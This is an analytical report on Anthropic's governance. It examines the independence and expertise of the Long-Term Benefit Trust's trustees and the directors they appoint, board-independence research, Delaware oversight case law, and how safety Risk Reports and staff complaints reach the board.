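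Candidates also meet the founders. When the foreign-policy expert Richard Fontaine joined the Trust in 2025, Anthropic quoted him as saying his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the Trust's team had made clear that the company took the challenges of AI seriously. Any careful candidate would want such a conversation, but it also lets the founders form an opinion of the candidate before the trustees ask for it.

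The one-year terms are meant to make trustees reassess each other often. They make it easy to drop a trustee who does no work, and the company cannot refuse to renew one it dislikes. But a trustee who regularly disagrees with the others needs their votes every year to stay.

Most of these rules come from descriptions that Anthropic and its lawyers published in 2023. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still reported on 22 October 2026 that the Trust's governing provisions were undisclosed. Readers can now check the published trust agreement to see whether the duty to consult has changed, how many votes it takes to elect a trustee, and whether the other trustees can remove a trustee before their term ends.

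The company may have more control over one of the directors the trustees choose. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which appears to rewrite another outlet's report, the trustees need the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove the seventh director.

### Nine trustees in three years

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Kahn (2026) confirmed his departure in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* and reported that one of the five seats was still empty on 21 October.

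Many of the trustees' links run through two organisations that Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, co-founded. GiveWell recommends charities and directs grants to them. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. Its members took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously earlier than most people. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

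| Trustee | Term | Main occupation as trustee | Documented links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Since 2023 | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Chief executive, RAND, a policy research institute | Open Philanthropy funded RAND and a research centre he had founded at Georgetown |
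| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Former colleague and housemate of Dario Amodei; adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Chief executive, Evidence Action, a global health charity | GiveWell directed grants to Evidence Action |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Effective Ventures US, then of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy |
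| Richard Fontaine | Since June 2025 | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | Open Philanthropy funded the Center |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, until July | Left to become an Anthropic executive |
| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Economist at the Brookings Institution; former chair of the Federal Reserve | None in Anthropic's announcement |
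| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Physicist at Harvard | Taught in the department where co-founder Jared Kaplan took his doctorate |

These links vary a lot in strength. Christiano's was personal. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI, shared a house with Karnofsky. A grant to a large institute such as RAND is much weaker evidence of its chief executive's loyalties. Stubbs and Kaplan overlapped at Harvard, but that does not show they knew each other.

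The search may have lasted a year, but one of Karnofsky's two organisations had employed or consulted each member of the first group, or funded their employer. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, also sat on the Anthropic board that chose them.

Shah is the only founding trustee who remains. Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Christiano was the only trustee who had spent his career on technical AI safety, and nobody with a similar background has replaced him. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave no reason for their departure, and both praised the company's leaders as they left.

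The trustees replaced them with experts in national security, law, economics and physics. This counts against the idea that a group that elects its own members will only choose people like themselves. But the new trustees' expertise also matched what the company needed. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and Anthropic wanted to work with governments. Bernanke joined about five weeks after the company filed its first draft prospectus. In the 9 July announcement (Anthropic, 2026), Daniela Amodei said his judgement would make the company better at anticipating AI's economic effects. That is a good reason to hire an adviser, but it doesn't show that he would stop her from releasing a model.

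The Trust has not had five members since Matheny left in December 2023. It had three for more than a year after Christiano's departure, and three again in the first half of 2026. With three members, two could choose a director or a new trustee if a simple majority decides. Cuéllar was presumably one of the three who elected Bernanke, about a month before Cuéllar went to work for Anthropic.

### What the ban on equity leaves out

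Trustees hold no Anthropic equity and cannot sell the Class T share, according to HeadTopics. The filing describes these arrangements as a way to minimise the trustees' exposure to the company's financial performance.

The ban on equity does not prevent Anthropic from paying trustees a fee for their time. A modest fixed fee would matter little to someone with a full-time job elsewhere, but a large one could make a trustee reluctant to lose the position. Anyone judging the arrangement would want to know how large the fee is, who sets it, and whether the company can stop paying it.

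Cuéllar's move exposes a larger gap, because a trustee with no equity can still hope for a job that comes with it. When he joined the Trust, he planned to return to Stanford University to run two programmes. Seven months later he was an executive of the company he had been overseeing. He presumably discussed the job with Anthropic while still a trustee, since he stepped down to take it. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company, and his experience made him an obvious candidate. But the next trustee with a background in government will know that serving on the Trust can lead to a job at Anthropic. A waiting period between the two roles would largely remove the problem.

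Trustees who run charities may have another indirect interest, because their charities could receive gifts that would be larger if Anthropic's share price is high. Founders and employees have pledged stock to charity, and Kahn reports that Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund that will donate to philanthropic organisations. At a valuation of $2 trillion, those shares would be worth about $100 billion. Shah's organisation could be a natural recipient of some of this money, although there is no sign that anyone has promised it any. It would be worth asking whether trustees' employers may accept such gifts.

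### Why acquaintance might weaken oversight

The objection to trustees from the founders' own circles is mainly that they may hesitate to criticise the founders, not that they may be corrupt. Most people find it harder to accuse a friend of recklessness than to accuse a stranger, partly because they trust the friend's explanation and partly because they will see the friend again. If the trustees also depend on the same funders as the founders, a public quarrel could hurt the trustees' own organisations.

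Shared beliefs may matter more than either. In the earlier example of the Monday release, the chief executive argues that a delay would hand the market to a less careful rival. Anthropic's founders built the company on a similar argument, that safety-minded people should be among those developing the most powerful models. A trustee who joined because they found that argument convincing may accept it again without asking whether it applies to the release in question.

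This kind of agreement doesn't require any connection to effective altruism. Dario Amodei welcomed Fontaine's appointment by saying that democracies needed to keep their lead in responsible AI development. A trustee who strongly agreed might resist a delay for fear of helping China, even if they had never met the founders before joining.

### What studies of ordinary boards found

Researchers have tested the objection on directors of large American companies, but not on trustees like Anthropic's, because there are too few of them. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They looked for things each director had in common with the chief executive, including university, military service, home region, academic field, industry and mutual acquaintances. They counted a director as socially dependent if at least two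 matched, because a single match could easily be a coincidence.

The usual test, which considers only financial and family ties, classed 87% of the boards as independent. When Hwang and Kim also counted social ties, only 62% remained independent, so more than a quarter of the boards that passed the usual test failed the stricter one. Companies whose boards passed both tests paid their chief executives roughly $3.3 million a year less and tied pay and dismissal more closely to performance. Hwang and Kim measured similarity and could only infer friendship from it. They also cannot fully rule out that some other feature of these companies explains both the social ties and the high pay.

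Cesare Fracassi and Geoffrey Tate dealt with part of that problem in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance* (2012). They used records of shared employers, education and outside activities to map connections between directors and chief executives at S&P 1500 companies. Powerful chief executives were more likely to get connected directors, so a simple comparison might have mistaken the effect of their power for the effect of the connections. The researchers therefore looked at what happened when directors died or retired, since the chief executive usually doesn't control the timing. Connections to the chief executive lowered the company's value, especially where other checks were weak, and companies with more of these connections made worse acquisitions.

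In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen calculated the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office, whether or not they were friends. The share averaged about half at S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010. As the share rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance, and their pay went up. Independent directors who had joined under the sitting chief executive behaved much like directors who were not independent.

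On this last measure, Anthropic's trustees would get the worst score, because Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began and all nine joined under him. Any company whose founder stayed in charge long enough would get the same score, so the score is weak evidence about the Trust. A more useful measure would be based on who chose the trustees. Anthropic's board chose all five in 2023, but only one of the four serving in late October 2026.

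### How far the findings apply to trustees

These studies measured whether directors protected stockholders' money. The trustees have a different task, and a friendly board could sometimes help with it. If a chief executive wants to delay a model for safety, friends on the board may protect him from angry investors. The studies suggest that ties make overseers more lenient, which is dangerous only when the chief executive is the one taking the risk. For example, friends may give him the benefit of the doubt when he wants to release a model too early.

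The trustees are also a step further from the decision, so a trustee who likes Dario Amodei could still elect a stern director. Over time, though, a lenient trustee is less likely to replace a lenient director.

The trustees' lack of equity could strengthen or weaken their oversight. It removes the pressure to put the share price first, but it also removes a financial reason to be strict with friends. An ordinary director who owns stock loses money when a friend who is chief executive makes a bad acquisition, while a trustee whose friend releases an unsafe model loses no more than anyone else. The trustee's only incentives to be strict are reputation and conscience.

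Connections can also improve a board's advice, since chief executives may tell more to people they trust. In *Costs and Benefits of "Friendly" Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions*, Breno Schmidt (2015) found that social ties were associated with better acquisitions where a company had much to gain from its directors' advice, and with worse ones where it needed close supervision. Anthropic describes its trustees partly as advisers, and friends may well be good at advising, but the Trust's power over the board exists for oversight.

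### How Delaware courts treat friendship

Delaware judges have disagreed for years about how much weight to give friendship. In 2003 the state's Court of Chancery considered a lawsuit that accused Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of trading on inside information. Oracle had asked two new directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims, and the professors recommended dropping them.

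Neither professor had any money at stake. But one of the accused was a Stanford professor who had taught one of them, another was a major donor to the university, and Ellison had given Stanford millions and discussed giving more. The judge, Leo Strine, ruled that the professors had not proved their independence, writing that "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus." He did not find that they had acted in bad faith, and he later ruled for the defendants on the insider-trading claims. The professors may therefore have reached the right conclusion, but stockholders had good reason not to rely on their judgment.

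The professors lost partly because the burden of proof was on them. Usually the court presumes that directors are independent, and the person suing must show otherwise. In a 2004 case about Martha Stewart's company, Delaware's Supreme Court held that friendship and shared social circles were not enough to overcome that presumption at the start of a lawsuit. Later plaintiffs succeeded with stronger facts, such as a director who co-owned a private plane with the controlling stockholder.

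Delaware's legislature made such claims harder in March 2025 by amending its corporation statute. Courts must now presume that a director of a listed company is disinterested in a transaction if the director is not a party to it and the board has found that they meet the stock exchange's independence test. A stockholder can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Under the amendment, nomination by an interested person is not, by itself, evidence against a director. The exchange's test covers mainly jobs, payments and family, so a director can pass it despite having the kind of ties that mattered in the Oracle case.

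Neither the presumption nor Nasdaq's independence test covers Anthropic's trustees, who are not directors. Their duties come from Delaware trust law and the trust agreement. Anthropic's description of them as independent of management and investors is therefore its own claim, and no exchange rule requires anyone to check whether a trustee used to share a house with the chief executive.

### The small-field reply

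Supporters of the original trustees can answer that the field of AI safety was tiny. Before 2023, most people who had thought hard about catastrophic risks from AI had worked together, shared funders or at least met, so a rule against such ties would have excluded nearly everyone who knew the subject.

Christiano is the best example. He helped develop the technique of training AI systems on human judgements of their answers, which companies still use to shape their models' behavior. He could have understood the failed tests in the Monday example. He had also lived with the chief executive. Keeping him off the Trust would have removed both its closest personal tie and its strongest technical expertise.

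The small size of the field may explain Christiano's ties to the founders' circle, but it cannot explain those of Bahl, Shah and Robinson. Bahl and Shah had made their careers in global health, and Robinson had run organisations. There were plenty of capable charity executives outside the circle. Shared values might explain these three trustees' ties to it. Anthropic may have wanted trustees who would take an unusual kind of risk seriously, and the effective altruism movement was an easy place to find them.

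The newer trustees lack much of that expertise but have more distance. Bernanke is probably the hardest to pressure. He has a Nobel Prize, led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and does not need Anthropic for his income or reputation. His resignation in protest would be front-page news. But someone would first have to persuade him that the test results were alarming, and he would have to decide whom to believe.

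Stubbs may partly fill the gap. He has spent his career judging whether measurements support a surprising claim, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. According to Kahn, he has also written about how to reproduce AI-assisted research when a model can answer the same question differently each time. Safety testers often face a similar problem, since one run may look harmless and the next may not. Stubbs has not specialised in dangerous AI behaviour, but he would probably notice a badly designed test.

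Anthropic still presents the Trust as having expertise in AI safety. NDTV Profit found that the prospectus lists AI safety first, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise. AI safety is the only one of those four fields without an obvious representative on the October roster.

The trustees could change this when they fill the empty fifth seat. The field has grown since 2023, and universities and government institutes now employ people who test advanced models and have never worked for Anthropic or relied on its founders' friends for money. Such a person would be harder to find than another distinguished generalist, but it is easier to find someone with both expertise and independence now than when the company picked its first five trustees.

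## Examine the directors the trustees appoint

The trustees have probably appointed four directors, all senior executives of large companies. Like the newer trustees, these directors have few known ties to the founders' circle. But none had made a career in AI safety, so they would need someone else to explain what an alarming test result means.

### Four executives

Jay Kreps joined Anthropic's board in May 2024. He was chief executive of Confluent, whose software moves data between a business's systems as it arrives. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, expressed confidence that Kreps could guide Anthropic through its next phase of growth, according to the summary in Plushcap's *Jay Kreps appointed to board of directors* (2024). In Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to board of directors*, Kreps said he looked forward to helping the company expand, build AI that businesses could trust and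 raise the standard for responsible deployment.

Reed Hastings joined a year later. He co-founded Netflix and led it for 25 years, until 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025). Shah cited his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's challenges for society. Advanced Television reported that Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on how AI will change work, relationships and education. These serious subjects are far removed from whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. His stake in Netflix gives him at most a mild financial interest in capable models, since studios hope generative AI will cut their costs.

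Hastings has confronted a fellow director before. In 2016, when he and the investor Peter Thiel both sat on Facebook's board, he emailed Thiel that endorsing Donald Trump showed "catastrophically bad judgment". Few directors put such criticism in writing, though the quarrel was about politics and Thiel was not the chief executive. Hastings is now Anthropic's lead independent director, according to The Standard. The role matters because Anthropic has made Daniela Amodei the chair of its board, and a chair usually sets the agenda. A lead independent director normally runs the meetings without executives, where directors would probably first share doubts about a chief executive.

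Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board on 13 February 2026. He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment without stating who had made it, noting only that stockholders and the Trust elect the board. It had credited the Trust with choosing Hastings and quoted Shah's reasons, but for Liddell it quoted only Liddell himself and Daniela Amodei, who praised his record in technology, public service and governance. If the trustees chose him, as the seat count suggests, the announcement does not include their reasons.

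Liddell's political connections may have been part of his appeal. In January 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, and in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*. A director who knew Trump's circle could help to settle the dispute. The same connections might also make him more willing to give up one of the two restrictions to reach a settlement, though nothing suggests that he has argued for this. Liddell is also a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion and could one day sell it to data centres.

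Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026. Daniela Amodei said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Of the four, he has the experience closest to judging whether a product is safe. Drug companies decide before a trial begins what will count as success, and they sometimes abandon a product after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

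Narasimhan's company, Novartis, was once slow to report bad news. In March 2019 a Novartis subsidiary learned of allegations that someone had manipulated data from animal tests of Zolgensma, a gene therapy for infants. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the treatment in May, but the company didn't tell the agency about the allegations until the end of June. Narasimhan defended the decision to investigate first. The agency judged that the evidence still supported the treatment, and Novartis promised to report credible allegations within five business days. The episode may have taught him to ask for bad results early, but at Anthropic he will depend on executives who may also want to finish investigating before they tell anyone.

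Narasimhan has the clearest business conflict. Anthropic is expanding into drug discovery, and in the month he joined, it bought the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio for $400 million in stock, according to Financial Express. Novartis could be Anthropic's customer, partner or competitor. If it were a customer, Nasdaq's independence test would automatically exclude him only if its payments exceeded 5% of Anthropic's annual revenue, or $200,000 if that is more. thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 as $35 billion, so Novartis could spend about $1.75 billion a year on Claude without making him fail the test. His fellow directors would have to decide whether a smaller relationship would affect his judgement.

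The three remaining directors may also own Anthropic stock, since the ban on equity covers only trustees. A prospectus is the place to start when judging their independence, because federal rules require it to disclose directors' pay and shareholdings, along with dealings above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest.

### Why Kreps left

Kreps announced on LinkedIn in May 2026 that he had stepped down. The reason is not publicly established; loops presumed he had a conflict of interest but cited no confirmation.

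IBM's agreement in December 2025 to buy Confluent for about $11 billion could plausibly have created such a conflict. IBM develops its own AI models and also has a partnership with Anthropic. If Kreps expected to work for IBM, he could hardly keep hearing Anthropic's plans as a director. He left ten days before Anthropic announced its first draft prospectus, when it would have had good reason to deal with any conflicts on its board.

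The dates are also consistent with a disagreement, and a private company does not have to explain why a director leaves. As a listed company, Anthropic must now report a director's resignation within four business days. It must also describe any disagreement over its operations, policies or practices that an executive officer knows led to the resignation. Outsiders should therefore learn more from the next resignation than from this one.

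### Good governance or AI safety

Anthropic's safety-focused trustees have not filled the board with people from the AI safety field, and Anthropic never quite promised that they would. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic promised AI safety expertise among the trustees, but for directors it promised only the accountability and incentives to balance stockholders' interests against the public benefit.

The board lost a director with a background in AI risk when the Trust began appointing people. Luke Muehlhauser, who left as Kreps arrived, had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk. Anthropic said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and the trustees did not remove him. But the trustees have since filled four seats without choosing anyone with a similar background.

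These appointments support thezvi's view of the Trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Shah described its role similarly when Narasimhan joined, telling Anthropic that the trustees appoint directors who will make sure the company "responsibly balances" its commitments to stockholders and to its mission as it grows. All four are sensible choices by that standard, since they have run large organisations, understand budgets and regulators, and don't need the position.

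Such a board might misjudge a test result. Suppose it reads in a safety test summary that the model gave dangerous help in 3 of 200 attempts. A failure rate of 1.5% may sound tolerable to someone used to software faults, but a specialist would ask how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt independently has a 1.5% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78). Narasimhan would probably see this, because a side effect that harms one patient in a thousand can stop a drug from being sold. He might still not know whether the testers had tried hard enough to make the model fail.

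He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard. The best argument for choosing directors mainly for their independence from the company is that the committee could hire specialists to advise it, but hiring can't make up for a lack of independence. Still, directors have to know enough to notice that they need advice, and they have to choose an adviser whom the executives did not recommend. One director with a technical background could help with both.

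### Whether executives are better at confronting a chief executive

Experienced executives might be better overseers than safety researchers, even without technical knowledge. They have presented bad news to boards and know how a manager can soften it. When a chief executive claims that an eight-week delay would lose a contract, a former chief executive can ask who at the customer said so and whether anyone has tried to renegotiate. Executives also know how to replace a leader without losing the staff. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to AI safety and sat on OpenAI's board in 2023, were willing to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last.

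There is little evidence, though, that executives make stricter directors in general. In *Why Do Firms Appoint CEOs as Outside Directors?* (2010), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz found that investors welcomed the first outside chief executive to join a board more than they welcomed other new directors. But these appointments had no detectable effect on the company's decisions, its operating performance or its own chief executive's pay, except that performance declined when two companies' chief executives sat on each other's boards. Chief executives also tend to join companies that resemble their own, which may mean that they choose boards they already approve of and so find little to change.

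The study covered ordinary companies, so it cannot show how Hastings or Narasimhan would handle a frightening test result. Directors who have been chief executives may also sympathise with the one they oversee. If they resented interference from their own boards, they may hesitate to interfere, especially with someone who knows the technology much better. Kreps and Narasimhan were both running companies when they joined the board, which left them limited time to study Anthropic's models.

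### What directors endorse when they join

All four directors praised Anthropic's approach when they joined. Hastings said he believed in it, and Kreps said it resonated with his values. Liddell called it "critical for our future", and Narasimhan credited the company with "setting the standard" for developing AI to benefit humanity. New directors nearly always praise the company they join, so these remarks are weak evidence of how they would vote.

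They do show how the board could fail to ask the most important question, which is whether the company should build the next model at all. Someone who thinks that nobody should build more powerful AI is unlikely to join Anthropic's board, and the trustees are unlikely to ask them to. The directors may then argue about the length of a delay or the size of a safety team while all assuming that the company should build the model. The Trust's designers assumed this too. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while still letting it earn profits for investors.

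Outside critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. If they are right, a board that delays a model by eight weeks achieves almost nothing.

Other critics think Anthropic worries too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have called Dario Amodei a "doomer", according to The New Indian Express, and in September 2026 the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." These critics would presumably prefer pharmaceutical and finance executives on the board to people from the AI safety field.

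### How much a director needs to doubt

A director can agree with Anthropic's mission without agreeing with its strategy, and can agree with both while opposing a particular release.

A director can oversee an AI company without doubting that AI should benefit humanity. But Anthropic's stated purpose also commits the company to "develop" advanced AI responsibly, and the law requires directors to weigh it. A director who believed that nobody should ever develop advanced AI would be at odds with that purpose. Still, "responsibly" leaves plenty of room for caution, and a director could argue that for now it means going no further than the current models.

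Anthropic's strategy is to compete at the frontier, on the theory that safety-minded developers should be among the leaders. This prediction could be wrong. Anthropic's example may make other companies more careful, or its products may push them to move faster. According to thezvi, the company's core business plan is now to use AI to build better AI, and it warns in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if this fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone, because it thinks most measures to slow development must cover the whole industry.

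Pursuing that plan could itself be the dangerous decision the Trust exists to stop. Directors therefore need to treat the plan as something evidence could overturn. They can believe in it when they join, as long as they can name the evidence that would change their minds and regularly check for it. For example, they might decide in advance to reconsider if rivals repeatedly cut their own safety tests short after Anthropic's releases.

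Directors most need to be skeptical about particular releases, and they can be while still accepting the strategy. In the Monday release example, the rival will not be ready for three weeks, so an eight-week delay would put the rival ahead for about five. A director can ask how many customers would leave in those five weeks and how many would return afterwards. The director cannot answer either question just by believing that Anthropic should be among the leaders over the next decade. A director who treats that belief as an answer will approve almost every release, because a rival will nearly always be about to launch something.

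### Why an opponent might achieve little

Defenders of the current appointments can reply that the other directors would ignore someone who rejected the whole enterprise, because they would know that person's vote before each meeting. Executives might also stop sharing their doubts with a director who treated each one as a reason to close the company.

A director who objects to every release gives the other directors no information about which ones are dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that one planned release in ten is dangerous. After this director objects to a release, the chance that it is dangerous is still 10%. If another director objects to 80% of the dangerous releases and 5% of the safe ones, an objection from that director raises the chance to 64% (0.08 ÷ 0.125), which gives the others a strong reason to listen.

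This is a good argument against giving all four seats to people who want Anthropic to stop, but a weaker one against giving one seat to someone with serious doubts about the strategy. Such a person could approve most releases and still ask, once or twice a year, whether the case for racing is sound. With one vote in seven, they could not stop the company alone, but the other directors would have to answer, and the minutes would record their answers.

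Distance from the founders does not guarantee this sort of doubt. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan had little to do with the founders' circle, yet all three praised the company's approach when they joined. An AI safety researcher who had worked with the founders for years might know where the strategy was weakest but find it painful to say so in front of them. So far the trustees have chosen people distant from the founders for every seat. They could choose someone with AI safety expertise for the seat Kreps left, which was still vacant in October.

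## Check what the directors and trustees are told

Directors who can read test results still need to see them before the company releases the model. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another co-founder decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the directors and trustees are usually told afterwards. Most of what they are told comes from management. Outside evaluators have worked inside the company since October 2026, but they appear to have no way to report directly to the board or the Trust.

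### From a failed test to the board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets voluntary rules for how the company manages catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months covering the company's released models and its riskiest internal ones.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They send the report to the directors and trustees only after approving it, along with their decisions and the internal criticism.

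Sam McCandlish is the responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He is also a co-founder, so directors who challenged a Risk Report would be challenging two of the seven people whose votes could help overrule the Trust.

In the example of the Monday release, suppose Anthropic published its last Risk Report a month earlier, so no new one is due before Monday. If the new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, the company must publish an analysis of its risks at release, but the policy doesn't require anyone to send that analysis to the board first. The directors could learn about the failed runs on the same day as the customers. Executives may well brief the board before every major release, but the directors would be relying on them to choose to do so.

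The trustees do get a veto in one situation. Anthropic might justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar dangers. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The chief executive's argument in the Monday example, that a delay would help a more dangerous rival, is similar. But the rule applies to Risk Reports, not to each release, and the policy leaves open who decides whether the argument played a major role. Executives who wanted to avoid a vote could give a different justification.

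The board could also remove this veto. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, but it doesn't need the Trust's consent. Such changes can be large. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic has since told investors that it is considering another update, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, so it is worth checking which version is in force.

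### What the trustees can ask for

Anthropic's policy requires the company to brief the trustees regularly on model training, test results, safeguards and risk analyses, but doesn't say how often. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. They may learn more in those conversations.

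An April 2026 revision made the briefings a formal requirement. It also allowed the trustees to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and required Anthropic to get their approval for its choice of reviewers. The trustees can therefore check management's account against the opinion of a reviewer they approved.

In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research (METR 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of model use with a small sample and questionable framing. Directors and trustees who accepted the report's reasoning in February would have waited about three months to learn that METR found it weak.

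The August report got a better review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, again about three months after the report.

Under the policy, an outside reviewer receives the Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. Even a review delivered on time would come too late for the Monday release. Anthropic hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the directors and trustees consider a report, which would make the trustees' power to request a review much more valuable.

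### How staff can raise an alarm

An employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously or by name, to the responsible scaling officer or to at least one executive who does not work under him. If the complaint is about the officer himself, at least one director must receive it. The policy doesn't require that director to be independent, so Daniela Amodei could fill the role. It also has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a separate reporting policy with more channels, including a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

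The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports. It gets prompt notice only when the company has substantiated a report and found a material safety risk. In the Monday example, a tester might complain on Friday that the directors' briefing left out the failed runs. The company would have to investigate before it owed the board prompt notice, and by then the model could be on sale. The policy does not include the trustees as recipients of either the quarterly update or the prompt notice.

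A dangerous release could also comply with every step of the policy, leaving no breach to report. California law partly fills this gap. Since January 2026, it has required large AI developers in the state to give staff who work on safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Directors must see these reports at least quarterly, but that is too slow for a release only days away.

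The best safeguard against a misleading Risk Report may be the number of people who read it. At least 200 employees receive the complete version, and some of them will probably know the tests well enough to notice if a frightening result is missing. Until July, all staff with regular clearance could read the complete report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The new minimum of 200 is about 4% of its roughly 5,300 staff. The others with regular clearance get a lightly redacted version.

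### The safety and risk committee

The board's safety and risk committee has only two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, so it can meet at short notice and read more than a full board would. But if Narasimhan had to step aside from a decision that affected Novartis, Liddell would be the only member left.

The Reuters account of the prospectus, carried by KSL, names the committee's members but gives no charter, meeting schedule or staff. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention the committee, and Risk Reports go to the whole board.

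The safety committee's charter would show whether it can investigate on its own. A strong charter would let members question any employee without asking the chief executive, hire their own experts at the company's expense, and see complete test results before a release, while a weak one might only let them hear presentations and make recommendations. Federal rules give a listed company's audit committee the authority and money to hire advisers, and require it to set up a confidential channel for complaints about accounting. Nasdaq does not require a safety committee, so the committee's powers depend on what the board gives it.

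### What the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing did not hear

Under Delaware law, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of the company's central risks, and must then monitor it. Stockholders who sue over this duty usually lose, but two cases that survived show what judges look for.

In 2015, three people died from listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. Executives had known for years of tests and inspections that found problems at the company's plants. According to the stockholders' complaint, the board had no food-safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring executives to report on it. Blue Bell responded that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the directors on operations. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court held that neither the regulatory compliance nor the briefings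 amounted to a system for the board itself to monitor food safety, and it allowed the stockholders' claim to proceed.

Boeing's chief executive was the only company executive on its board when two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Stockholders sued the directors, alleging that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the board. After the first crash, the chief executive assured the board that the plane was safe. The directors did not hold a call about the crash until nearly four weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the claim against the directors to go forward.

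Both courts ruled before trial, so the judges had to assume the stockholders' allegations were true. Blue Bell's case then settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to create an ombudsman programme for some employees, which would give the board another source of information.

Anthropic's board would probably meet this legal standard, because it has a safety committee and receives regular reports. But the standard is low. Directors can meet it by making an honest effort to stay informed, even if the information turns out to be late or wrong. Both companies also worked under detailed safety regulations, and Delaware judges are more reluctant to blame directors for misjudging a business risk that no law addresses.

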